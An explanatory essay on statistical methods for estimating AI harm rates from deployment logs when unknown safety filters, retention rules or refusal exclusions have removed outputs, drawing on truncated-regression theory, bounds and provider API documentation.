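# Estimating harm rates from deployment logs when an unknown safety filter has removed some outputs

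## What a deployment log leaves out and which harm rate is wanted

Companies that run AI systems store many of the requests people send and the system's responses. To estimate how often a system produces harmful output, evaluators sample these records, have a person or a grading model mark the harmful responses, and calculate the fraction marked. This rate describes ordinary use better than results from hand-written trick questions do. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. For GPT-5.4, they measured about 110 instances of disallowed sexual content and about 5 of extremist content per 100,000 responses.

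Many systems also run safety filters, though, and a log recorded after filtering lacks the outputs that were removed. To estimate the model's harm rate, and not only the rate among outputs that passed the filter, an evaluator has to use the remaining outputs to infer what is missing, often without knowing the filter's rule.

The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI's public safety report on its image models, describes a test that used prompts written to draw out images that break policy. With the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, 21.9% were blocked with no image shown, and 1.09% led to an unsafe image that the safeguards would have let through. An outside evaluator who received only the images that were shown would have about 781 images for every 1,000 prompts, 11 of them unsafe, and would report a harm rate of 1.4%. The other 219 attempts would be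 missing from the evaluator's data. If all of them would otherwise have led to unsafe images, the harm rate before the safeguards acted would be 23%, about sixteen times higher.

The prompts were adversarial, so neither figure describes everyday traffic. OpenAI's safeguards also reject some requests before the image model runs, so the 219 blocks are not strictly a count of harmful images. OpenAI published the blocks, but an evaluator with only the stored images would have no reason to suspect the number was 219 rather than 2.

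### The log and the filter

A *deployment log* is the stored record of requests and responses that an evaluator receives for analysis. A *filter* is any step that keeps an output out of that record, such as a classifier that blocks a response, a refusal that nobody stores, or a retention rule that drops part of the traffic. We define it broadly because the arithmetic below doesn't depend on why an output is missing. Williams and colleagues, for example, left out Temporary Chats, employee traffic, conversations with file attachments, and everything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding product Codex. They say their estimates best represent "this filtered slice of production traffic". None of those exclusions depends on how harmful a response was, but they can still change the harm rate if people who choose Temporary Chats ask for different things than people who don't.

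The *acceptance region*, S*, is the set of outputs that the filter lets through. Statisticians call it the survival set, which *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (2024) defines as the subset outside which samples are not observed. The *pass rate*, α, is the share of all generated outputs that reach the log. In the image test, α is about 0.78 if each blocked attempt counts as one output.

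Most of the statistical theory uses a number rather than a label of "harmful" or "harmless". Suppose, then, that each output has a *severity score*, a continuous measure of how harmful it is, and that an output counts as harmful if its score is above some threshold t. Suppose also that the filter uses the same score and removes everything above a cut-off c. If c is at or below t, the log contains no harmful outputs and shows a harm rate of zero, whatever the model produces. If c is above t, the log keeps only the milder harmful outputs, those with scores between t and c. An evaluator who judges the model's failures from these outputs will underestimate their severity as well as their frequency.

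Whether the filter leaves a trace matters a good deal. Under *truncation*, removed cases leave nothing, not even a count, whereas under *censoring* they leave a marker or a count but their content is lost. *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (Daskalakis, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) illustrates truncation with a clinical study of obesity that enrols nobody below a set weight. Its example of censoring is an insurance adjuster who sees every claim above the policy limit recorded as exactly the limit, and so knows how many such losses there were but not how large they were. In censored regression, the analyst also has the background variables of the cases whose outcomes are missing. The equivalent log would keep every prompt and blank out the blocked responses.

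The same data can fall on either side of this line, depending on the paperwork that comes with it. WildChat is a public collection of conversations that volunteers held with ChatGPT models. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), its release WildChat-4.8M holds 3.20 million conversations, and its makers produced it from a fuller version by taking out 1.54 million toxic ones. Somebody who has only the public file faces truncation, because nothing in it marks the gaps. Somebody who has also read the description can work out that 68% of the conversations passed, and now faces censoring. (That is a pass rate for whole conversations. It doesn't translate directly into one for single responses.)

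### Three harm rates and the identity that links them

People use "the harm rate" to mean at least three quantities, which differ in what they count and what they divide by.

| Rate | What it measures | Value in the image test |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filter harm rate, r_pre | Harmful outputs as a share of everything the model generated | 23.0%, if every block stopped a harmful image |
| Delivered harm rate, r_del | Harmful outputs as a share of what users received | 1.4% |
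| Logged harm rate, r_log | Harmful outputs as a share of what is in the log | 1.4%, if the log holds exactly the images shown |

Every generated output either reaches the log or doesn't. A fraction α does, and of those a share r_log is harmful. The remaining fraction, 1−α, does not, and of those some share is harmful too; call it r_hidden. Adding the two groups gives

r_pre = α·r_log + (1−α)·r_hidden.

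The identity requires no assumptions about the model or the filter. An evaluator can estimate r_log from the log to any desired accuracy, given enough outputs and a reliable grader. The log contains no direct information about r_hidden or, under truncation, about α, and a larger log would not provide any.

Rearranging shows how far off the logged rate is:

r_pre − r_log = (1−α)·(r_hidden − r_log).

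So the error is large when the filter removes many outputs, or when the removed outputs are very different from the ones that stayed. For rare harms, removing even a small share of outputs can cause a large error. Suppose a log has a harm rate of 110 per 100,000, the figure for sexual content above, after a filter has removed 1% of outputs. The pre-filter rate would be about 209 per 100,000 if 10% of the removed outputs were harmful and about 709 if 60% were, but the log could be identical in both cases.

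The logged rate can be too low or too high, depending on which outputs were removed. A safety classifier that works at all removes outputs that are worse than average, so r_hidden exceeds r_log and the logged rate is too low. Refusals are mostly harmless, so leaving them out of the log tends to make the rate too high. If a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 200 are refusals and 8 are harmful, the pre-filter rate is 0.8%, but a log without the refusals has a rate of 1.0%. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when a bias audit discards refusals, the denominator of the published rate is unspecified unless the auditor reports how often the model refused.

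The first term of the identity, α·r_log, also appears in the literature on guardrails (another word for filters of this kind). *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines "residual risk" as the probability that the model generates harmful content and the guardrail accepts it. This equals α·r_log when the log holds exactly what the guardrail accepts. Residual risk is easy to confuse with the delivered rate because both count harmful outputs that got through, but residual risk divides by all outputs generated rather than only those delivered. In OpenAI's test, the choice of denominator changes which category looks worse. An unsafe image got through for 0.52% of the prompts for sexual images and 2.86% of the prompts about violent and non-violent wrongdoing. But the safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and only 10.2% of the wrongdoing prompts, so unsafe images made up 4.8% of the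 images shown for sexual content and 3.2% for wrongdoing.

### When the logged rate is enough

The pre-filter rate is often not needed. If the question is how often users received harmful outputs, and the log contains every delivered output and nothing else, then r_log equals r_del and the logged rate is the one wanted. Correcting it for blocked outputs would count harmful outputs that no user received. The remaining work is ordinary sampling and grading.

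The condition about the log needs checking, because the stored responses may not be the same ones users received. A company may deliver a response without storing it, for example when its retention rule doesn't cover that traffic, and the log then misses any harm that response caused. It may also store a response that the filter then withheld from the user, so the log can include harms that didn't happen.

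The pre-filter rate is needed when the question is about the model itself. A filter is a separate component, and people can get around it, misconfigure it or remove it. For this reason, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that AI companies should publish test results from both before and after their safety measures are applied. A regulator needs the "before" results to prepare for jailbreaks, fine-tuning that strips out safeguards, or stolen model weights. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. When the researchers reworded the questions as requests an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them, while o1 and Gemini both complied with fewer than 15%. Compliance results alone would group o1 with Gemini, although o1 knows as much as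 GPT-4o. The paper measures capability and willingness, not the frequency of harm in real use, so the parallel with harm rates is loose, but the reason for wanting both numbers still applies.

Judging the filter also requires r_pre, because the filter's contribution is the difference between the harm the model generated and the harm that got through, and the log contains only the second. A logged rate near zero could come from a model that rarely generates harmful outputs, even if the filter catches almost none of them, or from a model that often generates them and a filter that catches nearly all.

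Comparisons between two models have the same problem when the models have different filters. Suppose model A produces harmful output 10% of the time and its filter removes 90% of it, while model B produces harmful output 2% of the time and its filter removes half. Assume that neither filter removes harmless outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs from each model, ten harmful ones remain in the log. The logged harm rate is 10 in 910 for A, or 1.10%, and 10 in 990 for B, or 1.01%. An evaluator with a realistic sample would conclude that the two models are equally harmful, though A produces harmful output five times as often as B.

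### The older problem in statistics

Economists met this difficulty in an experiment around 1970 that gave poor families in New Jersey and Pennsylvania a guaranteed income to test whether they would work less. The organisers removed any family whose income the year before was more than one and a half times the poverty line. Hausman and Wise (1976) described how this affects an analysis of earnings in *The Evaluation of Results from Truncated Samples*. Later statisticians usually cite their companion paper, Wise and Hausman's *Social Experimentation, Truncated Distributions, and Efficient Estimation* (1977).

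Suppose that earnings Y depend on education and other traits X through Y = Xβ + ε, where β holds the effects to estimate and ε is luck and everything else, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The data include a person only if Y is at or below a limit L. Someone with little schooling is usually included, lucky or not, but someone with more schooling has expected earnings close to L and so is included mainly if they had bad luck. Among the people in the data, more education therefore goes with worse luck. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, assumes that the two are unrelated, so its estimate of the effect of education includes some of the effect of bad luck and is too low.

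If ε is normally distributed, its average among the people observed is −σ·φ(k)/Φ(k), where k = (L − Xβ)/σ is the distance from expected earnings to the limit in standard deviations, and φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. If one group's expected earnings are two standard deviations below the limit and another's are exactly at it, the true gap between them is 2 standard deviations. In the truncated data, the first group's average relative to the limit falls only from −2 to −2.06, while the second group's falls from 0 to −0.80, so the gap shrinks to 1.26. Hausman and Wise found that least-squares estimates were strongly biased toward zero in the real data.

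The bias comes from selecting on the outcome. If the organisers had chosen families by education, least squares would have stayed unbiased, because luck would still have averaged out at every level of schooling. Similarly, a rule that drops all traffic from one product and a filter that drops responses for being harmful can both shift the overall harm rate in a log. But if the request's recorded features include the product, only the filter distorts the estimated relation between those features and the severity of the response.

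Hausman and Wise also found that their sample stayed skewed in later years, even though the income limit applied only to the year before the experiment. This was because about 86% of the variation in earnings left over after accounting for X came from lasting differences between people. Something similar could plausibly happen across categories of harm in a log. If a filter aimed at sexual content also removes many harassing responses, the logged rate of harassment will be too low even though nobody filtered for harassment.

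In the income data, the analyst knew the limit. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case where S* is unknown. It lists econometrics, astronomy, medicine, engineering and the social sciences among the fields where truncation arises. Its astronomical example looks most like a modern safety system. Whether a star appears in a survey depends on detector limits, design choices and catalogue filters applied one after another, and together these can remove several separate bands of brightness from the data.

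AI deployment logs are not on that list, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no published application of this theory to them. *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* (2026), the most recent follow-up, extends the theory to models of the time until an event occurs. Daskalakis and colleagues derive one consequence for machine learning, but it concerns training a single-layer neural network. Applying these methods to a log is therefore an extrapolation. The regression theorems apply when a numerical outcome depends linearly on known features, with normally distributed noise, and the filter acts on that outcome alone. In a log, the outcome is text, the severity score comes from a grader that the evaluator chose, and the filter made its decision without seeing that score.

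## Counting what was removed and bounding the harm rate

A count of the removed outputs would determine the pass rate α and leave r_hidden as the only unknown in the identity. An evaluator should therefore find out whether a count exists before modelling the missing outputs. Whether one exists depends on where the filter removed the outputs.

| Stage | Does the prompt survive? | Does a marker survive? | Does a count survive? |
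|---|---|---|---|
| Input blocking | Yes, with whoever sent it | Yes, an error code or stop reason | Yes, if the log keeps failed and empty responses |
| Model refusal | Yes | No, the refusal is ordinary text | Only after somebody classifies the responses |
| Output blocking | Yes, with whoever sent it | Yes, an error code or stop reason | Yes, if the log keeps failed and empty responses |
| User opt-outs and retention rules | Usually not | Sometimes, such as a stored classifier result | Sometimes, from usage or billing records |
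| The analyst's own exclusions | Yes, in the original file | Only if the analyst kept one | Yes, if the analyst reports it |

### What a blocked response leaves behind

The entries for blocking describe developers who use a model through an API, the interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's. They have the prompt because they sent it. As of early December 2026, the large providers differ considerably in what they send back.

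According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier declines a request to one of Anthropic's Claude models, the response still has web status code 200, which means success. Its stop reason is "refusal", its content is empty or partial, and it usually includes a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The response also includes counts of tokens (words or parts of words), so a developer can tell whether the model had written anything before the block.

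According to Google's *Safety settings*, when a filter blocks content in the Gemini Interactions API, the request fails with status code 400 and Google doesn't return the content. Three of the four error codes for a block mean that a filter stopped the input, but the fourth, "safety", can mean that it stopped either the input or the response. So an evaluator who counts "safety" errors knows how many exchanges are missing, but not how many outputs the model generated. The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, and each developer chooses the thresholds, so two companies' logs of the same model can have different acceptance regions.

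Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, uses both signals. Its *Content filtering overview* says that a blocked prompt returns a 400 error. A blocked response returns a success status with the finish reason "content_filter" and usually no text.

A developer who stores only successful responses therefore loses every Gemini block and every blocked Azure prompt, and has no count of either. The same developer keeps Claude's blocks, but as empty messages that a later cleaning step could easily delete. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring error rates alone will miss these blocks. It also distinguishes them from refusals that the model writes itself. Those arrive as standard text with no marker, so a developer can count them only by recognising their wording.

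Anthropic also lets developers pass a declined request to a second Claude model automatically, so the user gets an answer and the log has no visible gap. The response names the model that answered and includes a block recording the handover. For about an hour, later turns in the conversation can go straight to the second model. These turns lack the block, but the usage record still identifies them. An evaluator who groups responses by the model requested would attribute the second model's answers to the first, while one who groups by the model that answered would drop from the first model's sample the turns where it was most likely to produce harmful output.

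Some blocks also prevent future outputs. OpenAI runs checks on some GPT-5 requests before it sends any text, and if a check fails, the response never starts. After a violation it considers near-certain, OpenAI can block the end user's identifier, and every later GPT-5 request from that identifier returns an error, whether or not the request is harmful. Because r_pre counts only outputs that the model generated, it excludes requests stopped at the input. But an evaluator who wants to know how the model would behave with its safeguards off has to treat these requests as missing outputs too.

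### Retention rules can select in the opposite direction

Opt-outs and retention rules usually remove the prompt along with the response. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days, and approved customers can keep their content out of these logs. Under similar arrangements, Anthropic generally stores neither inputs nor outputs but retains the results of its safety classifiers. This is a fairly pure case of censoring, because an evaluator with access to those results could count the flagged exchanges but not read them.

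A retention rule can leave a log with too many harmful outputs, which is the opposite of the error a safety filter causes. OpenAI reserves the right to apply "Safety Retention" to specific customers and models, which lets it keep content that its classifiers flag as a potential violation even if the customer has otherwise opted out of storage. When a user deletes a chat in one of Anthropic's commercial products, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days, but keeps flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

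Suppose that 100 of 100,000 chats are harmful, that the classifiers flag exactly those 100, and that users delete 60% of all chats. Once the deletions take effect, storage holds 39,960 harmless chats and all 100 harmful ones. The harm rate in storage is 0.25%, compared with a true rate of 0.1%.

Developers' own logs have a milder version of this problem. According to Google's *Data Logging and Sharing*, Gemini logs expire after 55 days by default unless the developer saves them to a dataset. Each project can save up to 1,000 logs by default. Developers will tend to save the logs that interest them, so these datasets are a poor basis for estimating any rate.

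### When the analyst throws the refusals away

Analysts who exclude responses themselves can examine what they removed. Kashif and colleagues tested what a routine exclusion can hide. They gave three small open models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Of the 720 responses, 360 dealt with how the model would feel about situations such as renting the person a room, and 360 dealt with what should be done, for example about housing assistance. They then applied a typical cleaning rule, which drops any response that contains a phrase like "I can't" or is shorter than 50 characters. They scored the rest with seven instruments for measuring bias: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models acting as judges.

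The rule removed 158 responses, of which 154 were real refusals, all from Llama 3.1. In the first set, Llama refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15. In the second, it refused 58 North Korean prompts and 33 American ones, a ratio of 1.76. After cleaning, the second set had only two Llama responses to North Korean prompts.

Adding the refusals back didn't recover the disparity. Most of the instruments that distinguished between responses rated a polite refusal as unbiased, so adding refusals made the responses look less biased for the group that Llama refused more often. On the first set, the ratio of North Korean to American scores fell from 2.16 to 1.95 on one word list, and from 2.38 to 2.03 when Llama 3.1 was the judge. The ratio rose on the other word list, HurtLex, only because the list includes "can" and the software splits "can't" into "can"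 and "t".

The count of refusals depended on which apostrophe the search matched. Twenty of Llama's refusals in the second set used a curly apostrophe. A search for only the straight apostrophe misses them and changes the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15.

These results come from one model with 8 billion parameters and from prompts designed to bring out bias. North Korean prompts may also trigger refusals because of sanctions rather than prejudice. The results therefore don't show how common such gaps are. But this gap in the evidence is the easiest to fill, because the analyst still has the responses. Kashif and colleagues want auditors to publish the refusal rate and break it down by group.

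### What a count implies without any assumptions

Once there is a count, the evaluator can put limits on the pre-filter rate. Suppose a system generated 1,000,000 outputs and a filter blocked 20,000 of them. Graders found 98 harmful outputs among the 980,000 in the log, so the logged harm rate is 0.01%. The economist Charles Manski is known for asking what data like these imply before anybody makes an assumption about the missing cases. The share of blocked outputs that were harmful, r_hidden, must lie between 0 and 1. Putting those two values into the identity gives

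α·r_log ≤ r_pre ≤ α·r_log + (1−α).

If none of the blocked outputs were harmful, the pre-filter rate is 98 in a million. If all of them were, it is 20,098 in a million. The upper limit is 205 times the lower one, and the data fit every rate in between equally well.

The distance between the limits is 1−α, the share of outputs that the filter removed, regardless of the size of the log. Chance variation in a count of 98 is roughly ±20, or ±0.002 percentage points. A log a hundred times larger would cut that to about ±0.0002 points, but the limits would still be 2 percentage points apart if the filter still removed 2% of outputs. An evaluator who publishes only the sampling error would be leaving out the much larger uncertainty.

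How quickly the estimate moves with r_hidden is easier to see in a table.

| Harmful share of the blocked outputs | Harmful outputs in total | Pre-filter harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98 | 0.0098% |
| 0.49% | 196 | 0.0196% |
| 10% | 2,098 | 0.2098% |
| 50% | 10,098 | 1.0098% |
| 100% | 20,098 | 2.0098% |

If only one blocked output in about 200 was really harmful, the filter has already hidden as much harm as the whole log contains.

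Assuming a ceiling on r_hidden can narrow the range far more than other assumptions, but to set one, the evaluator needs to know how often the filter blocks harmless outputs. It also seems safe to assume that blocked outputs are at least as harmful on average as the ones that passed, but this only raises the lower limit from 0.0098% to 0.0100%.

The providers' documentation contains some clues about what their filters block. Anthropic charges for a request blocked before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. Biology is one of these and cybersecurity isn't, so a blocked cybersecurity request is presumably weaker evidence of harm than a blocked biology request. Gemini's filters act on how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be, so the blocked outputs aren't necessarily the worst ones. These details might help to rank categories, but somebody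 has to read a sample of the blocked outputs to estimate r_hidden.

The same limits apply to comparisons between models. To be certain that a second model generates harm more often than this one, an evaluator would need to find more than 20,098 harmful outputs in the second model's log for every million outputs it generated. With fewer, the first model could still be worse. In practice, people will make assumptions rather than meet such a demanding standard, but the bounds show how much their conclusions depend on those assumptions.

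If there is no count of removed outputs and α could be anything above zero, the pre-filter rate could be almost anything from 0 to 100%. A higher known minimum for α narrows this range. If the operator can vouch that at least 95% of outputs reach the log, the same logged rate of 0.01% implies a pre-filter rate between 0.0095% and 5.0095%.

Francis Galton faced this problem in 1897, as Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues (2018) recount in *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples*. He had the registered speeds of American trotting horses, but the register only admitted horses that covered a mile in two and a half minutes or less. Nobody had recorded the slower horses or how many there were. In place of a count, Galton assumed that the times of all the horses, including the slow ones, followed a normal distribution, and he estimated its mean and spread from the fast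 ones.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose a log contains 999 harmless outputs for every harmful one. If there is no filter, the model produces harmful output 0.1% of the time. If a filter hides 99% of the harmful outputs and none of the harmless ones, the model generated 100 harmful outputs for every 999 harmless ones, so its true rate is 100 in 1,099, or 9.1%. If the filter hides 99.9% of harmful outputs, the true rate is about 50%.

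An evaluator who labels every output in the log perfectly still can't tell these cases apart. A count of blocked outputs would distinguish them, because the first case has none and the second has 99 for every 1,000 outputs in the log. But in a third case, a poor filter also blocks 99 outputs, all of them harmless, and the true rate is 1 in 1,099, or 0.09%. The second and third cases give the evaluator the same log and the same count, but their harm rates differ a hundredfold.

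If the log gives each output a severity score as well as a yes-or-no label, the evaluator can look at the distribution of scores as well as how many exceed the threshold. A sharp drop at some value would suggest a cut-off there. Galton's method also relied on the shape of a distribution, since the times of the fast horses follow part of a bell curve and one can try to work out the rest from that part. But Galton knew exactly where the register's cut-off was.

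### Why shape is not enough when the filter could be anything

Suppose severity scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and an output is harmful if it scores above 2. In world A, the average score is 0 and 2.3% of outputs are harmful. In world B, the average is 1 and 15.9% are harmful. The two bell curves cross at a score of 0.5.

The filter in world A keeps all outputs with scores above 0.5 and a fraction e^(x−0.5) of milder outputs with score x. The filter in world B keeps all outputs with scores below 0.5 and a fraction e^(0.5−x) of more severe outputs with score x, which is 22% at a score of 2 and 8% at a score of 3. Each filter reduces its world's bell curve to the lower of the two curves at every score, so the remaining distributions are identical. In both worlds, 61.7% of outputs pass the filter, and 3.7% of the outputs in the log are harmful.

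World B's filter behaves much like an ordinary safety classifier, and world A's filter behaves much like a system that doesn't store bland refusals. Even if the evaluator knew that the scores were normally distributed, knew their standard deviation, and had unlimited data and an exact count of the blocked outputs, the true harm rate would still be uncertain by a factor of seven.

Daskalakis and colleagues use this construction to prove a limit on estimating a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance when the acceptance region is unknown and unrestricted. Even with infinitely many samples, no method can guarantee an estimate within (1−α)/2 of the truth, where α is the pass rate. The error is measured in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. With a pass rate of 61.7%, the limit is 0.19.

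I described the filter above as keeping a fraction of the outputs at each score, but an acceptance region is a fixed set. In the proof, a single coin toss for each possible score determines whether that score is in S*. Because the scores are continuous, no exact value comes up twice, so nobody can tell from the log whether the filter is a fixed set or tosses a new coin for each output.

A region like this is so jagged that two scores differing only in the tenth decimal place can be on opposite sides of its boundary. A filter could produce similar jaggedness in a deployment log without being designed to. Since the filter has no access to the evaluator's severity score, it may well pass one of two outputs with nearly equal scores and block the other. A sensible classifier could therefore look as erratic along the severity scale as the one in the proof. The theorem doesn't address this case,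 since it is about normal variables, but the possibility is a reason to take the example seriously.

Assuming that the unknown region is simple makes the problem solvable in principle. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Learning Truncated Gaussians*, describe earlier work showing that a moderate number of samples is enough to find a normal distribution's mean if the region comes from a family of low complexity. They study regions formed by cutting a limited number of rectangles out of the space, which are among the simplest regions. The samples contain enough information to find the mean, but for a broad class of algorithms that work from averages over the data, the computing effort grows faster than any fixed power of the number of dimensions. An evaluator who assumes a simple region may therefore still be unable to compute the answer.

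### How far a small filter can move an average

If the filter removes only 2% of outputs, the average of a well-behaved distribution usually changes little. For example, the top 2% of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lies above 2.05. Removing it lowers the mean of what remains to −0.049, a shift of about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

*Mean Testing under Truncation beyond Gaussian* (Wang, Oliveira and Gouleakis, 2026) works out how badly truncation can affect mean testing for non-Gaussian distributions. An unknown filter can hide any part of the distribution with total probability up to ε, and the analyst has to decide whether the true mean is zero or at least a given distance from zero. The worst-case effect depends on how heavy the tails are, which the paper measures by a bound ν on the p-th moment, so that (E|X−μ|^p)^(1/p) is at most ν. A bound that holds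 for a larger p rules out heavier tails.

The hidden cases can contribute at most ν·ε^(1−1/p) to the mean, by Hölder's inequality. The paper assumes that at least half of the cases pass, so dividing by the share that passes gives a maximum shift of 2ν·ε^(1−1/p). If the distance to be detected is below a constant multiple of ν·ε^(1−1/p), no test can succeed, even with infinite data. If it is more than twice the maximum shift, a fairly simple test works given enough samples.

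A variable with only two values is enough to prove that the floor exists. Let the variable equal 0 with probability 1−ε and ε^(−1/p) with probability ε, so that its mean is ε^(1−1/p). A filter that removes the second value leaves only zeros, just as if the mean were zero. With ε at 2% and p equal to 2, the hidden value is about 7.1 and the mean is 0.14, nearly three times the shift in the normal case. Reducing the filtering also helps less when tails are heavy. Halving ε to 1% lowers the two-point mean only to 0.10, while the shift in the normal case falls almost by half, to 0.027.

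Wang and colleagues also find that the floor drops to order ε, even with heavy tails, if the distribution's median equals its mean in every direction and its density is at least some constant c everywhere within a distance r of the centre. Removing a share ε of the cases then shifts the median by at most ε/c, if ε is less than c·r. The analyst can estimate the median from the log and use it in place of the mean. For the unit normal with r = 1, c is 0.24, so removing 2% of cases can shift the median by at most 0.083. Removing the top 2% shifts it by 0.025.

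This escape helps little with harm rates. A harm rate is the mean of a label that is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for the rest. The label can't exceed 1, so it has no heavy tail, and the floor is already of order ε. The assumption-free bounds give the same figure, since their width is 1−α. If harm occurs in 0.01% of logged outputs and the filter removed 2% of all outputs, an uncertainty of order ε is 200 times the logged rate. The median doesn't help either, because when harm is rare the median label is 0 before and after filtering, whatever the true rate.

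## Correcting the estimate when the filter is known

An evaluator who knows the filter's rule can replace the wide bounds with a single estimate if the severity scores follow a distribution of known shape. The two worlds could produce identical logs only because their filters differed, so knowing the filter removes that ambiguity. A 2018 paper by Daskalakis and colleagues cites results by the statisticians Harold Hotelling and John Tukey showing that, for a known S*, exactly one normal distribution matches the mean and variance of the scores that passed.

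### A log with no harmful outputs

Suppose that users send 1,000 ordinary requests and 100 risky ones, and that the model generates one output for each. Output scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 for ordinary requests and 2 for risky ones. An output is harmful if it scores above 2, and the filter removes exactly the harmful outputs and their requests. The evaluator knows the cut-off and can tell an ordinary request from a risky one, but doesn't know how many outputs were removed.

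About 2.3% of the ordinary outputs and half of the risky ones score above 2. The log therefore keeps about 977 ordinary outputs and 50 risky ones, and none of them is harmful. The true pre-filter harm rate is about 73 in 1,100, or 6.6%. (These are expected numbers. A real log would vary around them.)

Ordinary least squares fails here as it did in the earnings example. One group's mean is again two standard deviations below the limit and the other's is at the limit, so the fitted gap again shrinks from 2 to 1.26. Risky outputs average 1.20 in the log, and an evaluator who took that as their mean before filtering would put a risky output's chance of scoring above 2 at 21% instead of 50%.

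### The truncated likelihood

Daskalakis and colleagues study a regression model of the same form as the earnings model. Applied to a log, a list of d numbers, x, describes each request, and the score is

y = w·x + ε,

where w holds the d coefficients to estimate and ε is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The pair (x, y) reaches the log only if y is in S*. In the example, x is (1, 0) for an ordinary request and (1, 1) for a risky one, w is (0, 2), and S* is every score up to 2.

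The standard approach is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the w that makes the observed scores most probable. Without a filter, the probability density of a score y is φ(y − w·x), and maximising it over the data gives least squares. With a filter, an output had to pass to be in the log, so the density has to be divided by its chance of passing, P(x) = Pr(w·x + ε ∈ S*). Taking logarithms and dropping a constant, each logged pair contributes

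ℓ(w) = −½(y − w·x)² − log P(x).

The first term is the least-squares criterion. The second favours values of w under which fewer outputs would have passed. With the second term, the estimated mean for risky requests can be 2 even though no logged score is that high, because the filter removed outputs that scored above the cut-off.

To find the best w, the evaluator follows the gradient, the direction in which ℓ rises fastest:

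∇ℓ(w) = (y − m(x))·x, where m(x) is the mean of w·x + ε given that it lies in S*.

The least-squares gradient is (y − w·x)·x. Correcting for the filter only replaces the ordinary prediction, w·x, with the mean of the truncated normal, so the evaluator compares each logged score with the model's prediction for logged scores rather than for all scores.

Suppose the evaluator starts from the least-squares fit and guesses that risky outputs average 1.20 before filtering. If that were right, the risky outputs left in the log after a cut-off at 2 would average 0.83. They actually average 1.20, so the guess has to go up. When it reaches 2, the predicted average in the log matches the observed 1.20, and the gradient is zero.

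Any maximum the search finds is the global one, because ℓ is concave for any S*. Its curvature depends on the variance of the truncated scores, which is 0.89 for ordinary requests and 0.36 for risky ones, compared with 1 if there were no filter. A logged risky output therefore carries only about a third as much information as an unfiltered one. The standard error of the risky mean is about 0.23 with the 50 logged outputs, but would have been 0.10 with all 100.

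### Replacing the formula with queries

For a single cut-off, m(x) has a simple formula. A more complicated rule may have no usable formula, but the evaluator does not need one if they can run membership queries, which test whether a given output would pass the filter.

The trick is rejection sampling. A computer draws a score from the normal distribution with mean w·x and asks the filter whether it would pass. If it wouldn't, the computer discards it and draws again. The first score that passes has exactly the truncated normal distribution, so on average it equals m(x). This works however strange the shape of S* is. The regression algorithm uses it as follows:

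1. Shuffle the log and choose a starting guess for w.
2. Take the next logged pair (x, y). Pick a logged request x′ at random, and draw scores with mean w·x′ until one passes. Call it z.
3. Add a small multiple of y·x − z·x′ to w, with smaller steps as the algorithm goes on.
4. If the new w is outside an allowed region, move it to the nearest point inside.
5. At the end of the log, return the average of all the guesses.

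The quantity in step 3 is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole log, and its errors average out over many steps. The procedure is called projected stochastic gradient descent: "stochastic" refers to the noise and "projected" to step 4. ("Descent" is because the paper minimises −ℓ.)

The projection keeps the number of queries manageable. If the guess for the risky mean reached 6, only about one draw in 32,000 would pass, and a single step could take tens of thousands of queries. The allowed region excludes such guesses by limiting how badly w can fit the logged scores.

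The analysis so far treats the filter as a rule about scores. A real filter takes text, so even an evaluator with permission to query it couldn't submit a score of 1.7 directly.

### What the theorems guarantee

Daskalakis and colleagues make two main assumptions. The first is that the logged requests had a reasonable chance of passing the filter, at least in a certain average sense; the paper's example of a sufficient minimum is 1%. The second is that the requests vary enough in every direction. If the log contained only ordinary requests, for example, we could not use it to estimate the coefficient for risky ones. The features and coefficients must also be bounded.

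Under these conditions, the error in w after n logged outputs is at most a constant times √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about d/ε² logged outputs, and halving the error takes four times as many. Kouridakis and colleagues point out that no method can improve on this rate, even without truncation. They prove a similar result for a known S* under weaker conditions, which allow unbounded features if extreme values are rare enough and require only that the overall pass rate isn't too small.

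In a simulation with ten features, Daskalakis and colleagues took cases whose expected score was below 2 and kept only those that scored above 4. Least squares quickly converged to coefficients that were too large, and more data didn't correct them. The new method's error kept shrinking at the predicted rate.

The rate leaves out a constant that depends heavily on how much the filter removes. The proof guarantees a curvature of only e^(−16)·a^10, times a factor for how the requests vary, where a is the minimum chance of passing the filter. When a is one half, e^(−16)·a^10 is about one ten-billionth, while the truncated variances in the example are 0.36 and 0.89. The theorem shows that the method works, but I wouldn't use it to choose a sample size.

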